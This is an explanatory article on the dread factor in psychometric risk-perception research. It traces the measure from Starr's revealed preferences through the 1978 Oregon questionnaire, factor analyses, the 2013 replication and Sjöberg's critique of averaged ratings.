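# The dread factor in Paul Slovic's research on risk perception

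## How the 1978 questionnaire study came about and what it asked

The dread factor, or dread risk, is a statistical measure in the psychology of risk perception. It combines several judgments that people make about a hazard, including how much gut-level dread they feel, how little control they have over it, how many people it could kill at once and how likely it is to be fatal. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who worked together in Eugene, Oregon, derived it from surveys that began in the 1970s. They asked laypeople to rate the riskiness of many activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on numerical scales, and then analyzed the ratings statistically to find patterns. This approach is called the psychometric paradigm.

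In this research, perceived risk is the number a person gives for how risky a hazard is, which can differ greatly from what recorded deaths would suggest. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that dread was the most important factor in predicting perceived risk. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople judged it and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce the risk. Experts' judgments followed expected yearly deaths instead.

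### Starr's revealed preferences

The surveys grew out of a dispute over policy. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" He wanted a quantitative basis for national decisions about large technologies, and he looked for it in records of what society already tolerated. His method, known as revealed preferences, assumed that society arrives by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of any activity. If so, accident statistics and economic data show how much risk people will accept for a given benefit, and nobody needs to ask them.

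Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, retraced how Starr applied the revealed preference method. He began with mining, where accident rates rose roughly with the cube of wages. He then estimated the risk of death and the money value of the benefit for several other activities, and drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Some of the estimates needed bold assumptions. Starr valued electric power by considering how much national output might disappear without it, which gave about $1,000 per person, almost a quarter of American output per head. Otway and Cohen showed that an equally simple method, using the utilities' share of output, gave about $100.

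From the curves Starr concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of benefit. With R for risk and B for benefit,

R ∝ B³

so an activity that brings twice the benefit can carry eight times the risk. He also concluded that the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards that bring the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

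Neither number held up when Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data. They fitted curves to his points by computer and found that risk rose with about the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then multiply acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones. The two curves also crossed, so there was no fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk. The mining result did not hold up either. Miners earn a basic wage for their labor whatever the danger, and after Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for it, risk rose almost linearly with the remaining pay.

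Otway and Cohen dropped natural hazards from the involuntary curve because Starr had assigned them no benefit. This left only three data points, and moving any one of them would bend the curve sharply. Otway and Cohen did not present their own exponents as better laws. They wrote that Starr had attached proper caveats to his results, but that others were citing his formulas without those caveats.

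### Why Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly

More data might have made the curves more reliable, but they would still have rested on the same assumptions. Starr assumed that the preferences visible in old records last long enough to predict future ones, and that people had known the risks they were running and chosen sensibly among them. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, doubted that people have the knowledge and rationality that economic approaches presume. Otway and Cohen similarly objected that people accept or refuse a risk as they perceive it, while the records contain only its actual level. A high death rate in some activity could mean either that people weighed the danger and accepted it or that they were unaware of it.

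So Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly about the risks and benefits they saw and the level of risk they would accept. Answers of this kind are called expressed preferences. This method has its own weakness, which Slovic and colleagues acknowledged: people may have vague or unstable preferences and still give a number on a questionnaire. A participant can also demand that cars be five times safer without giving anything up.

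### The questionnaire

The 76 participants in the 1978 study were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organization, and their husbands. The researchers described the League as "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group" and published no detailed breakdown of the participants. A sample like this can show whether ordinary adults can do the task and how ratings of different hazards are related within one socially aware group, but it can't be used to estimate what share of Americans think pesticides are too dangerous.

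Each participant worked through the same 30 activities and technologies:

- **Transport:** motor vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles, railroads, commercial aviation and general (mostly private) aviation
- **Sport:** high school and college football, hunting, mountain climbing, skiing and swimming
- **Medicine:** prescription antibiotics, contraceptives, surgery, vaccinations and X-rays
- **Work:** fire fighting, police work and large construction
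- **Consumer goods:** alcoholic beverages, smoking, food coloring, food preservatives, home appliances, power mowers, spray cans and handguns
- **Energy and farming:** electric power, nuclear power and pesticides

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013, copying the original instructions as closely as they could, and gave the wording of the tasks in *What makes risk acceptable* (2016). Participants first read a warning: "This is a difficult, if not impossible, task." The instructions then compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety, where people must decide even though nobody has all the facts.

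One group rated only risk and the other only benefit. The risk group considered the chance of dying from each activity for everyone it affects. For electricity, that included the risk of electrocution and the danger to the miners who dig the coal. The benefit group considered the jobs, money, enjoyment, health and anything else of value that each activity gives society over a year. Both groups had to judge gross amounts, so a person rating the benefits of swimming had to ignore drownings.

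Participants used index cards to put the 30 items in order, then gave the lowest item a 10 and rated the others in proportion. A 12 meant 1.2 times as risky (or beneficial) as the lowest item, and a 200 meant 20 times. The scale had no upper limit, and the highest average ratings were 250 for risk and 274 for benefit. Because the ratings are ratios to whatever item each person ranked lowest, they cannot be converted into deaths per year.

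Both groups then judged whether each item's present risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one that is "good enough", meaning that further safety would not justify restricting or altering the activity. Lower speed limits, for instance, make cars safer but restrict how people drive them. Participants who found an activity too risky wrote down how many times safer it would have to be, and those who thought it could be riskier wrote down how many times riskier.

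The researchers turned each answer into an adjustment factor. "Five times safer" becomes 5, "acceptable now" becomes 1, and "twice as risky would be fine" becomes ½. They averaged the factors with the geometric mean, which a few extreme answers distort less than they distort an ordinary average. Acceptable risk then follows by division:

acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ adjustment factor

In an invented example, the risk group gives an activity an average rating of 50, and participants on average want it to be 5 times safer. Its acceptable risk is 50 ÷ 5 = 10. If they had instead thought it could be twice as risky, the acceptable risk would be 50 ÷ ½ = 100.

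The benefit group never rated risk, so the calculation for that group combined its adjustment factors with the risk group's average ratings.

Finally, participants rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales, finishing one scale before starting the next. Each scale measured a risk characteristic, a quality of the hazard that might explain people's reactions to it.

| Risk characteristic | Question | 1 means | 7 means |
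|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Do people take on the risk voluntarily? | voluntary | involuntary |
| Immediacy | Does death or injury come at once or later? | immediate | delayed |
| Knowledge of the exposed | How precisely do the people exposed know the risk? | known precisely | not known |
| Scientific knowledge | How precisely does science know the risk? | known precisely | not known |
| Control | Can you avoid death or serious injury by skill or diligence? | uncontrollable | controllable |
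| Newness | Is the risk new and novel, or old and familiar? | new | old |
| Chronic or catastrophic | Does it kill people one at a time or in large numbers at once? | chronic | catastrophic |
| Common or dread | Can people think about it reasonably calmly, or do they feel great dread, as a gut reaction? | common | dread |
| Severity | If a mishap or illness happens, how likely is it to be fatal? | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal |

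On the control and newness scales, 1 is the alarming end, so a high score does not always indicate a more alarming risk. The dread scale is a single item, the common-or-dread question, whereas the dread factor combines that item with others. The researchers chose all nine characteristics in advance, and participants could not add their own.

The questionnaire required 330 judgments from each person: 30 ratings of risk or benefit, 30 judgments of acceptability and 270 ratings of characteristics. Answers within each group agreed far more than random answers would, scoring 0.77 in the benefit group and 0.50 in the risk group on a scale from 0 (no common ranking) to 1 (identical rankings). Some of that agreement probably arose because the participants were alike.

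### What the answers showed about risk and benefit

Participants said the activity should be safer in 50% of their judgments, that its risk was acceptable in 40%, and that it could be riskier in 10%. These results fit poorly with Starr's premise that society has already found the best balance between risk and benefit. If it had, most of the judgments should have been "acceptable." Slovic and colleagues concluded that people are dissatisfied with how markets and regulators have balanced risk against benefit. The makeup of the sample weakens that interpretation somewhat because, as Fox-Glassman and Weber pointed out, an environmentally minded group may consider an activity too risky at a lower level of risk than other people would.

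People tended to want proportionally larger cuts in risk for the hazards they saw as riskier. Average risk ratings correlated with the adjustment factors at 0.66 among people who had rated risk and 0.75 among those who had rated benefit, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The 1978 paper, however, reported little systematic relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. (Slovic described this result differently in a 2016 retrospective, but Fox-Glassman and Weber's summary of the original study agrees with the 1978 paper.) The result also contrasts with Starr's curves, in which existing risks rose steeply with benefits.

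A relation appeared when the researchers replaced existing risk with acceptable risk. Participants would tolerate more risk from activities with greater benefits, with correlations of 0.42 in the group that had rated risk and 0.31 in the group that had rated benefit. Fischhoff (1995) wrote in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* that people can accept large risks that bring large benefits and reject small ones that "bring no good".

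The correlations are modest, though. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in acceptable risk that is associated with variation in benefit, about 18% in one group and 10% in the other. With only 30 items, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant on the usual two-sided test, so the lower one could be due to chance. Slovic and colleagues took the expressed-preference studies as support for Starr's general idea that people tolerate more risk when the benefit is greater. The studies do not support his third-power relationship, because a simple correlation cannot test it.

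Benefit leaves most of the variation in acceptable risk unexplained. Starr had emphasized whether people take a risk voluntarily. In the 1978 data, two dimensions that summarized all nine characteristics helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. Voluntariness was only one influence, and familiarity, control, knowledge and catastrophic potential (the capacity to kill many people at once) seemed to matter as well.

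## How averaged survey ratings produced the dread factor

The nine scales in the 1978 questionnaire overlapped. For example, hazards that participants considered voluntary also tended to get high ratings for control and knowledge. When ratings on several scales rise and fall together, a few underlying dimensions may describe the hazards almost as well as all of the scales do. Researchers call these dimensions factors and find them with factor analysis.

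### From ratings to factors

The first step is to average the roughly 20,500 ratings of risk characteristics from 1978 across respondents, which leaves 270 numbers, one for each hazard on each scale. This aggregate analysis keeps the differences between hazards but discards the differences between people, a loss that critics later objected to.

The analyst then correlates each pair of scales, treating each hazard as one data point. Nine scales make 36 pairs. A correlation can be negative, down to −1, when hazards rated high on one scale tend to be rated low on the other.

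Next the analyst extracts the factors, usually by principal components analysis, in which each factor is a weighted sum of the scales. The first factor is the weighted sum that captures the most variation among hazards. Each later factor captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The analyst stops when another factor would add little.

The factor loadings help the analyst interpret the result. A loading is the correlation between one scale and one factor, from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the scale's variance that the factor accounts for. Because the factors are uncorrelated, these shares can simply be added. In 1978 the dread scale loaded 0.67 on one factor and 0.60 on the other:

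0.67² + 0.60² = 0.45 + 0.36 = 0.81

So the two factors together account for 81% of the differences among hazards in average dread ratings.

The analyst names each factor by choosing a label that fits the scales loading heavily on it. Finally, each hazard receives a score on each factor, which is a weighted sum of the hazard's average ratings. With two factors, the scores are the hazard's coordinates on a flat map.

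### The two factors of 1978

Fox-Glassman and Weber reprinted the loadings that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978). The original names of the factors were "technological risk" and "severity."

| Scale | A high rating means | Loading on technological risk | Loading on severity | Variance explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 79% |
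| Immediacy | delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 69% |
| Knowledge of the exposed | not known | 0.88 | −0.39 | 93% |
| Scientific knowledge | not known | 0.88 | −0.28 | 86% |
| Control | controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | 75% |
| Newness | old | −0.87 | 0.14 | 78% |
| Chronic or catastrophic | catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | 69% |
| Common or dread | dread | 0.67 | 0.60 | 81% |
| Severity of consequences | certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | 84% |

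The technological risk factor accounted for 59% of the total variance in the nine scales, and the severity factor for 21%. A hazard with a high technological risk score was typically involuntary, new, poorly understood and hard to control. Severity depended mostly on how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and partly on dread and catastrophic potential.

Neither of the two 1978 factors, technological risk and severity, is the dread factor in its later form. The later factor includes lack of control, but in 1978 the control scale loaded −0.83 on technological risk and only −0.24 on severity. (The loadings are negative because 7 on this scale means controllable.) Involuntariness was almost unrelated to severity, and the dread scale itself loaded nearly equally on both factors. Fox-Glassman and Weber match severity with what later studies called dread risk. Their introduction applies the later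 names to the 1978 results, which makes the 1978 factors look more like the later ones than they were.

The ratings had not necessarily changed much, though. An analyst can rotate both factors by the same angle, like turning the axes of a graph while the points stay put. The two factors together still explain as much as before, but every scale's loadings change. If the 1978 axes turn by 42 degrees, one of them passes through the dread scale. The calculated loadings on that axis are 0.90 for the dread scale, 0.83 for catastrophic potential, −0.78 for control, 0.69 for fatality and 0.68 for involuntariness, which is close to the later dread factor. Lack of knowledge, delay and newness load mainly on the other axis, much as they do on the later unknown factor. Choosing this angle guarantees a high loading for the dread scale, but not for control or involuntariness. So the later pattern was largely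 present in the 1978 ratings, although the published axes did not line up with it.

The Eugene group did rotate its factors in *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article that compared League members with students, members of a community service organization called the Active Club, and experts. The researchers again found two factors, which appeared to be the same in all four groups.

### The larger survey and the 1987 map

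Nine scales and 30 hazards were a small basis for a general theory, so Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein ran a larger survey in 1978 and 1979. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) described the survey in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* before reanalyzing its data. The 175 participants, 90 women and 85 men, rated 90 products, technologies and activities, from hair dyes and bicycles to nuclear power plants, on 18 risk characteristics. The added characteristics included the threat to future generations and equity, meaning whether the people who bear a risk also get the benefits. Participants also estimated yearly deaths and rated several kinds of benefit.

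The best-known picture from this research is a map in Slovic's 1987 *Science* article *Perception of Risk*, which places 81 hazards on two factors derived from 18 characteristics. The horizontal axis is the dread factor. People see hazards toward the right as dreaded, uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfair in how they distribute risks and benefits. The vertical axis is the unknown factor. People see the harm from hazards toward the top as unobservable, new, delayed and poorly understood by science and by the people exposed.

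Nuclear reactor accidents are in the upper right, high on both factors. Nuclear weapons score even higher on dread, but they are in the lower right because their effects are immediate and well known. Handguns are also in the lower right, with a much lower dread score. DNA technology, which in the 1970s meant research that combined genes from different organisms, is near the top of the map because people found it highly unfamiliar, though they dreaded it less than reactor accidents. Bicycles are in the lower left because riders choose the risk, understand it and have some control over it. The upper left contains hazards such as microwave ovens and saccharin, which seemed poorly understood but not very frightening.

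Each hazard's score is relative to the other hazards on the list. A bicycle's low score means that it inspires less dread than the average hazard on the list, and its score would be different on a list made up entirely of sports.

The larger survey also produced a third factor, which reflects how many people are exposed to a hazard and doesn't appear on the two-dimensional map. Slovic and colleagues found it moderately related to perceived risk. When they made the hazards more specific, for instance by dividing nuclear power into uranium mining, radioactive waste transport and reactor accidents, the factors hardly changed.

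The choice of scales can change which factors emerge. Gregory and Mendelsohn ran their own factor analysis on the larger survey's data, including its benefit and mortality measures, and got four factors: catastrophic accidents, immediacy, social benefits and fatalities. Effects on future generations and personal benefits both loaded on the catastrophic accidents factor. Because a factor summarizes answers to the questions researchers chose to ask, "the dread factor" is shorthand for a similar cluster of scales found in several studies that asked similar questions.

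### What catastrophic potential and lack of control add

Since the dread factor combines several scales, a hazard can rank differently on the factor than on the dread scale. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 ratings, surgery had the second-highest average on the dread scale, 4.58 out of 7, behind nuclear power. Commercial aviation averaged slightly lower, at 4.49, but ranked second on the dread factor. Participants thought they had about equally little control over the two. But they rated aviation 6.00 for catastrophic potential, the potential to kill many people at once, and surgery only 2.28. They also considered an aviation mishap more likely to be fatal.

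Catastrophic potential especially mattered in judgments of nuclear power. For *Rating the Risks*, participants estimated how many people each hazard would kill in an average year, then gave a multiplier for a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over 25% expected 100,000 or more. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against an accident of that size in the next year, with 100 reactors running, were about 2,000,000 to 1.

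The two sets of numbers are not entirely comparable, because the official maximum excluded later deaths from cancer, which participants may have been counting. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also noted that a review committee had found the study's margins of error for the official odds too narrow. Still, an estimate of 100,000 deaths is about 30 times the official maximum. *Rating the Risks* attributed much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its recorded deaths to fear of disaster. This explanation doesn't extend far beyond nuclear power, because most of the 30 hazards have little potential to cause a disaster.

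Comparing nuclear power with diagnostic X-rays also shows that radiation alone does not produce dread. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that people do not dread X-rays in the same way, even though X-rays carry similar risks of cancer and genetic damage. They suggested that nuclear power's association with weapons makes it seem uncontrollable, lethal and potentially catastrophic. X-rays lack all three qualities, so the comparison cannot show which matters most.

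Lack of control is harder to assess because in 1978 it had almost no direct correlation with perceived risk (−0.04). Voluntariness (0.08) and newness (0.05) were also nearly uncorrelated with perceived risk, and catastrophic potential did not correlate significantly on its own. The dread scale correlated with perceived risk at 0.64, and severity did so about as strongly. People can feel in control of a hazard and still consider it very risky, as with smoking or motorcycles.

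The meaning of control also changed between the surveys. The 1978 question was about the exposed person's own skill or diligence. In the larger survey, according to Gregory and Mendelsohn, the control scale measured how far proper action could reduce the likelihood or number of deaths. A nuclear plant's neighbors have no control in the 1978 sense, but its operators might have a good deal of control in the later sense. Lack of control in the later dread factor therefore covers more than the exposed person's helplessness.

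### What drives dread and perceived risk

Gregory and Mendelsohn wanted to know which features of a hazard a risk manager could change to reduce public concern. They took the average ratings from the larger survey and dropped six items, such as terrorism and warfare, which left 84. They then used regression, a method that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, to predict ratings on the dread scale and perceived risk separately. Neither outcome is the dread factor itself, so their results do not directly describe it. They left out control because they thought it depends mostly on the type of hazard, not on what a manager does.

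The simpler model used six features and explained 74% of the variation in dread and 81% of the variation in perceived risk. The coefficients below are standardized, so they can be compared.

| Feature of the hazard | Effect on the dread scale | Effect on perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Greater threat to future generations | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| More immediate harm | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Greater catastrophic potential | 0.21 | −0.10 (not significant) |
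| More expected deaths per year | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.37 |
| More personal pleasure | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| More economic benefit | −0.28 | −0.14 |

The clearest contrast is that hazards people expected to kill more Americans got higher ratings for risk but not for dread. Smoking and alcohol help explain the difference, since people can believe that these habits kill a great many users and still think about them calmly. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that researchers should not treat dread and perceived risk as the same thing.

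They went further and wrote that expected mortality "does not explain dread at all," which is too strong given their own robustness check. In that check, they collapsed each seven-point scale into low, middle and high, and sorted expected deaths into three groups (10 or fewer, 11 to 99, and 100 or more). Expected mortality then predicted dread, with a significant coefficient of 0.23, and the effect of immediacy became much weaker. A few hazards with enormous death tolls may have hidden the relationship in the original analysis. Dread and perceived risk still differed, because the mortality coefficient for perceived risk also rose, to 0.62.

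Voluntariness, which Starr considered so important, predicted dread when Gregory and Mendelsohn tested it alone but had almost no effect once they added the other features to the model. They suspected that it stands in for equity or personal benefit. Their other coefficients have the same problem to some degree, because regression has trouble separating the effects of features that usually occur together. For example, hazards that threaten future generations also tend to have catastrophic potential.

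The negative coefficients for benefits mean that people gave lower risk ratings to things they enjoyed or considered economically useful. Gregory and Mendelsohn took this as evidence that people subtract some of the benefits from the harm when they rate risk. The 1978 study, by contrast, found little relationship between risk and benefit ratings. But that study compared overall ratings from separate groups of participants, whereas Gregory and Mendelsohn controlled for other features of the hazards.

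### From dread to regulation

The dread factor became prominent because it predicted both perceived risk and the demand for strict regulation. Scores on the unknown factor generally did not correlate strongly with perceived risk. In his 1987 article, Slovic redrew the map with larger dots for the hazards people most wanted regulated, and the dots were larger toward the high-dread side.

A cyclist can wear a helmet or stop riding, but someone who lives near a reactor can't do much about the risk alone, and the people who profit from the reactor may live elsewhere. It is sensible to want strict regulation in that situation, which may explain why average ratings of dread and desire for regulation are correlated. The surveys don't test this explanation, and they don't show that reducing dread would reduce the demand for regulation.

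If dread does drive that demand, a good safety record may do little to reduce it. Gregory and Mendelsohn warned that lowering expected deaths might have little effect on dread or on public support for a technology, and suggested that its supporters might do better to emphasize its benefits. In 1985, Slovic and colleagues had similarly doubted that information campaigns about safety would win over opponents of nuclear power. They thought that convincing evidence of its benefits, perhaps during an energy shortage, had a better chance.

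## Repeat studies and criticism of the dread factor

The 1978 results came from 76 fairly like-minded people in one American state, so it made sense to put the same questions to a different group. In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber did this with 83 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant earned $3 for about 90 minutes of work. The researchers excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions, which left 75.

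The rankings had hardly changed in 35 years. The 1978 and 2013 rankings of the 30 items correlated at 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Handguns and nuclear power got the highest risk ratings, and food coloring and preservatives got the lowest. The 2013 participants agreed with each other less than the League members had (0.37 against 0.50 for risk), as one would expect in a more varied group.

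Two factors again explained most of the differences among hazards. The unknown factor accounted for 47% of the variance and the dread factor for 37%, and a third factor would have added only 6%. Loadings on the dread factor were 0.90 for the dread scale, −0.88 for control, 0.85 for catastrophic potential, 0.67 for fatality and 0.65 for involuntariness. Fox-Glassman and Weber concluded that lack of control and involuntariness had become part of dread since 1978, and that dread had gained influence, perhaps because of 24-hour news.

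The position of the axes may explain the change just as well. Both studies published unrotated factors. Rotating the 1978 axes toward the dread scale gives loadings for control and involuntariness close to those of 2013. The rotated axis also accounts for 42% of the 1978 variance, slightly more than the dread factor's share in 2013. So the ratings give little reason to think that dread became more important.

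Some individual hazards shifted between 1978 and 2013. Nuclear power scored very high on both factors in 1978. In 2013 it still had the highest average on the dread scale but ranked only 10th of 30 on the unknown factor. Commercial aviation became less dreaded. Vaccinations and school football rose on both factors, and Fox-Glassman and Weber connected these increases with public disputes about vaccines and publicity about concussions. For vaccinations, participants also saw the widest gap between what scientists know about the risk and what the people exposed to it know. The samples were too small to test any of these shifts statistically.

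### What failed to repeat

In 1978, people wanted proportionally larger safety improvements for the hazards they considered riskier. By 2013, that relationship and the link between acceptable risk and benefit had disappeared.

| Correlation | Group | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk and desired reduction | rated risk | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Perceived risk and desired reduction | rated benefit | 0.75 | 0.25 |
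| Acceptable risk and benefit | rated risk | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| Acceptable risk and benefit | rated benefit | 0.31 | −0.12 |

None of the 2013 correlations is statistically significant. The two failures are also connected, because acceptable risk depends on the desired reduction.

People called the present risk acceptable in 66% of their judgments, up from 40%, and wanted more safety in 26%, down from 50%. Fox-Glassman and Weber thought the most likely reason for the change was that many of the activities had actually become safer.

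Some of the published figures are hard to believe. Participants who had rated risk apparently wanted skiing and police work to be about 12 times safer on average, yet were content with the current safety of smoking and handguns. That average is especially odd because only a quarter of all judgments called for more safety. The correlation of 0.19 follows from the table as printed, so if some values were printed beside the wrong activities, that mistake alone could have hidden a real relationship. Nothing in the paper establishes such a mistake, but the failed replication deserves limited weight until someone checks the data.

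The 2013 data also contradict the idea that people fear whatever is new and poorly understood. Together the two factors explained 60% of the variation in perceived risk, but while higher dread went with higher perceived risk, a higher score on the unknown factor went with lower perceived risk, by about the same amount. This may be partly because the least understood items on the list tended to be ones like food coloring that people did not expect to kill them (fatality loaded −0.70 on the unknown factor).

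### Sjöberg's objection

Fox-Glassman and Weber averaged the ratings over participants, as the original researchers had. Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, had already argued in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) that almost all of this research had used the same misleading method, so the number of successful replications was irrelevant to its validity.

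Sjöberg's central claim, made in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), is that the model explains only around 20% of the variance in individual answers. The well-known figures of 60% or more come from averages. Sjöberg explained in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) that averaging removes errors and individual differences, which leaves smooth data that a simple model can fit easily. Social scientists call it the ecological fallacy to assume that a relationship between group averages holds equally for individuals.

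Other researchers got similarly low figures. Willis, DeKay and colleagues reviewed studies that had kept people's answers separate in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (2005). In one of these studies, Gardner and Gould asked residents of two American states about six hazards. Ratings of dread, catastrophic potential, expected deaths and scientific understanding explained an average of 29% of the differences in perceived risk, ranging from 14% for nuclear weapons in one state to 46% for handguns in the other. The average share explained was 22% in Sjöberg's study of 36 hazards and 24% in a study of 13 hazards by Marris and colleagues.

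Sjöberg also argued that the original questionnaires had an important gap, because none of their nine scales covered whether a technology seems unnatural or immoral. He called this factor tampering with nature and tested it in two surveys, one about nuclear waste and one about a Chernobyl-type disaster (Sjöberg, 2000). It predicted perceived risk much better than the standard dimensions did, and they lost most or all of their predictive power when he added it to the same equation.

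That is a serious problem for the claim that dread explains public opposition to nuclear power. But both surveys were about nuclear risks, and people are less likely to see bicycles or surgery as tampering with nature. Even together, the standard factors and the new one explained only 28% of the variance in perceived risk for nuclear waste and 20% for an accident, according to Willis and colleagues.

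Sjöberg preferred a model based on attitude, general sensitivity to risk and specific fear, which explained well over 30–40% of the variance in perceived risk. These predictors are rather close to perceived risk itself, since someone who fears radiation and dislikes nuclear power will almost inevitably call it risky.

Sjöberg also wrote in his 2006 paper that dread "has not been measured in an appropriate manner" and has little power to predict perceived risk. The wording of the 1978 dread scale gives some support to the complaint about measurement. Participants judged whether *people* have learned to live with a risk or have great dread of it, so they were reporting beliefs about other people's feelings, not necessarily their own. The dread factor is even less purely emotional, because its other scales measure beliefs about the hazard. A high score could therefore reflect a fairly calm judgment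 that an accident would be terrible. Sjöberg considered the severity of the consequences the most important aspect of a risk.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Sjöberg thought that people probably decide first that something is dangerous and then come to dread it. The surveys can't rule this out, since they measured dread and perceived risk at the same time.

Risk ratings also depend on whose risk people have in mind. Sjöberg found that people usually rate a risk as larger for others than for themselves, especially when they think they can control it, as with smoking. They seem to rate the risk to others unless a questionnaire specifies otherwise. The instructions in the 1978 study explicitly covered everyone an activity affects. Yet for technologies and environmental hazards, people's demand for government action depends more on the risk they see to themselves.

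### How averaging raises the figures

A simple invented model shows how the same ratings can produce both very high and very low figures. Suppose each hazard has one true score, and these scores have a variance of 1 across hazards. A person's dread rating is the true score plus personal noise with a variance of 1.25, and their risk rating is the same true score plus separate noise with the same variance. All the noise is independent.

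Each individual rating then has a total variance of 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, of which only the true score is common to dread and risk. The correlation between the two ratings is 1 ÷ 2.25, and squaring it gives the share of variance they have in common:

(1 ÷ 2.25)² ≈ 0.20, or 20%

Now suppose that 76 people rate every hazard and a researcher averages their answers. Averaging divides the variance of the noise by 76, which leaves 1.25 ÷ 76 ≈ 0.016:

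(1 ÷ 1.016)² ≈ 0.97, or 97%

Both figures are correct, but the 20% measures how well one person's dread of various hazards predicts that person's risk ratings, while the 97% measures how well average dread predicts average perceived risk. A regulator can use the averages to learn which technologies worry the public most, but they make individual reactions look far more predictable than they are.

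The model treats all differences between people as random noise, though some are stable disagreements. If half of a group dreads vaccines and the other half is calm, the average is a mild unease that nobody in the group feels.

### Comparing hazards and comparing people

The low figures in Sjöberg's argument came partly from keeping individual answers separate and partly from a change in the question being studied. Fischhoff and his colleagues wanted to know why nuclear power seems riskier than bicycles, while most of the individual-level studies examined why some people consider nuclear power riskier than other people do.

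In the invented model, a hazard has the same true score for everyone, so when different people rate a single hazard, their answers differ only because of noise. Dread and risk would then share 0% of their variance instead of 20%. In real data the relationship also weakens, though not to zero. Willis and colleagues noted that when Slovic's group reanalyzed its own data in 1986, the correlation between dread and perceived risk dropped from 0.68 across hazards, using averaged ratings, to a mean of 0.19 across people rating the same hazard.

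Willis, Fischhoff and colleagues separated the two changes by analyzing one set of ratings in four ways. Thirty people from the Pittsburgh area rated 34 environmental hazards on 17 characteristics and judged each hazard's overall risk. The table gives the share of variation in the overall risk judgments that three factors explained.

| | Differences between hazards | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|
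| **Averaged ratings** | 81% | 66% |
| **Separate ratings** | 62% | 48% |

The top left cell shows the result of the traditional method. For the top right cell, the researchers averaged each person's ratings over all the hazards and then compared people. The bottom row gives the mean result of separate analyses, one for each person on the left and one for each hazard on the right. Starting from the traditional method, not averaging the ratings lowers the figure by 19 points, and comparing people instead of hazards lowers it by 15. Critics who compared the top left cell with the bottom right had attributed the whole drop to averaging.

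An earlier experiment by Kraus and Slovic, which Willis and colleagues also reviewed, kept the comparison between hazards the same for average and individual ratings. Seven characteristics explained a median of 94% of the variation in average risk ratings and 69% for individual participants, which is a substantial drop but still much higher than 20%.

The Pittsburgh percentages may be inflated. With about 30 data points, three predictors would explain roughly 10% of the variation even if the ratings were random. The participants were also unusually well educated, which may have made their answers more consistent. The study tested the argument about averaging, not the dread factor itself, because its three factors were ecological impacts, aesthetic impacts and scientific understanding.

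The researchers also used the factors from the averaged ratings to predict each person's judgments of ecological risk. On average, they explained 46% of the variation in a person's judgments. For 22 of the 30 participants, greater ecological impact went with a significantly higher risk rating. Factors based on averages therefore provide some information about individuals, though much less than about the group.

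Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, repeated the test in Santiago, Chile, with more traditional hazards and characteristics. They confirmed that averaging inflates the relationships, but found that comparing people instead of hazards reduced the explained variation by a similar amount. Sjöberg was right that the high figures do not apply to individuals, but the contrast between 60% and 20% exaggerates the effect of averaging.

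### Newer evidence on the number of factors

When researchers study differences between people, the scales do not always group in the usual way. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) used three sets of survey data on how Americans saw COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each disease. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality consistently loaded on a dread factor, and lack of knowledge among scientists and among the public did so on an unknown factor. But for two of the four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

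Control may vary separately from dread in this way because people who fear a disease equally can differ in how far they can avoid it. A nurse and someone who works from home might both consider COVID-19 deadly, but the nurse has less choice about exposure. Hazards that people see as uncontrollable can still be the ones they dread most on average, so this does not directly contradict the older maps. But researchers who study a single disease shouldn't assume that one dread score also measures control.

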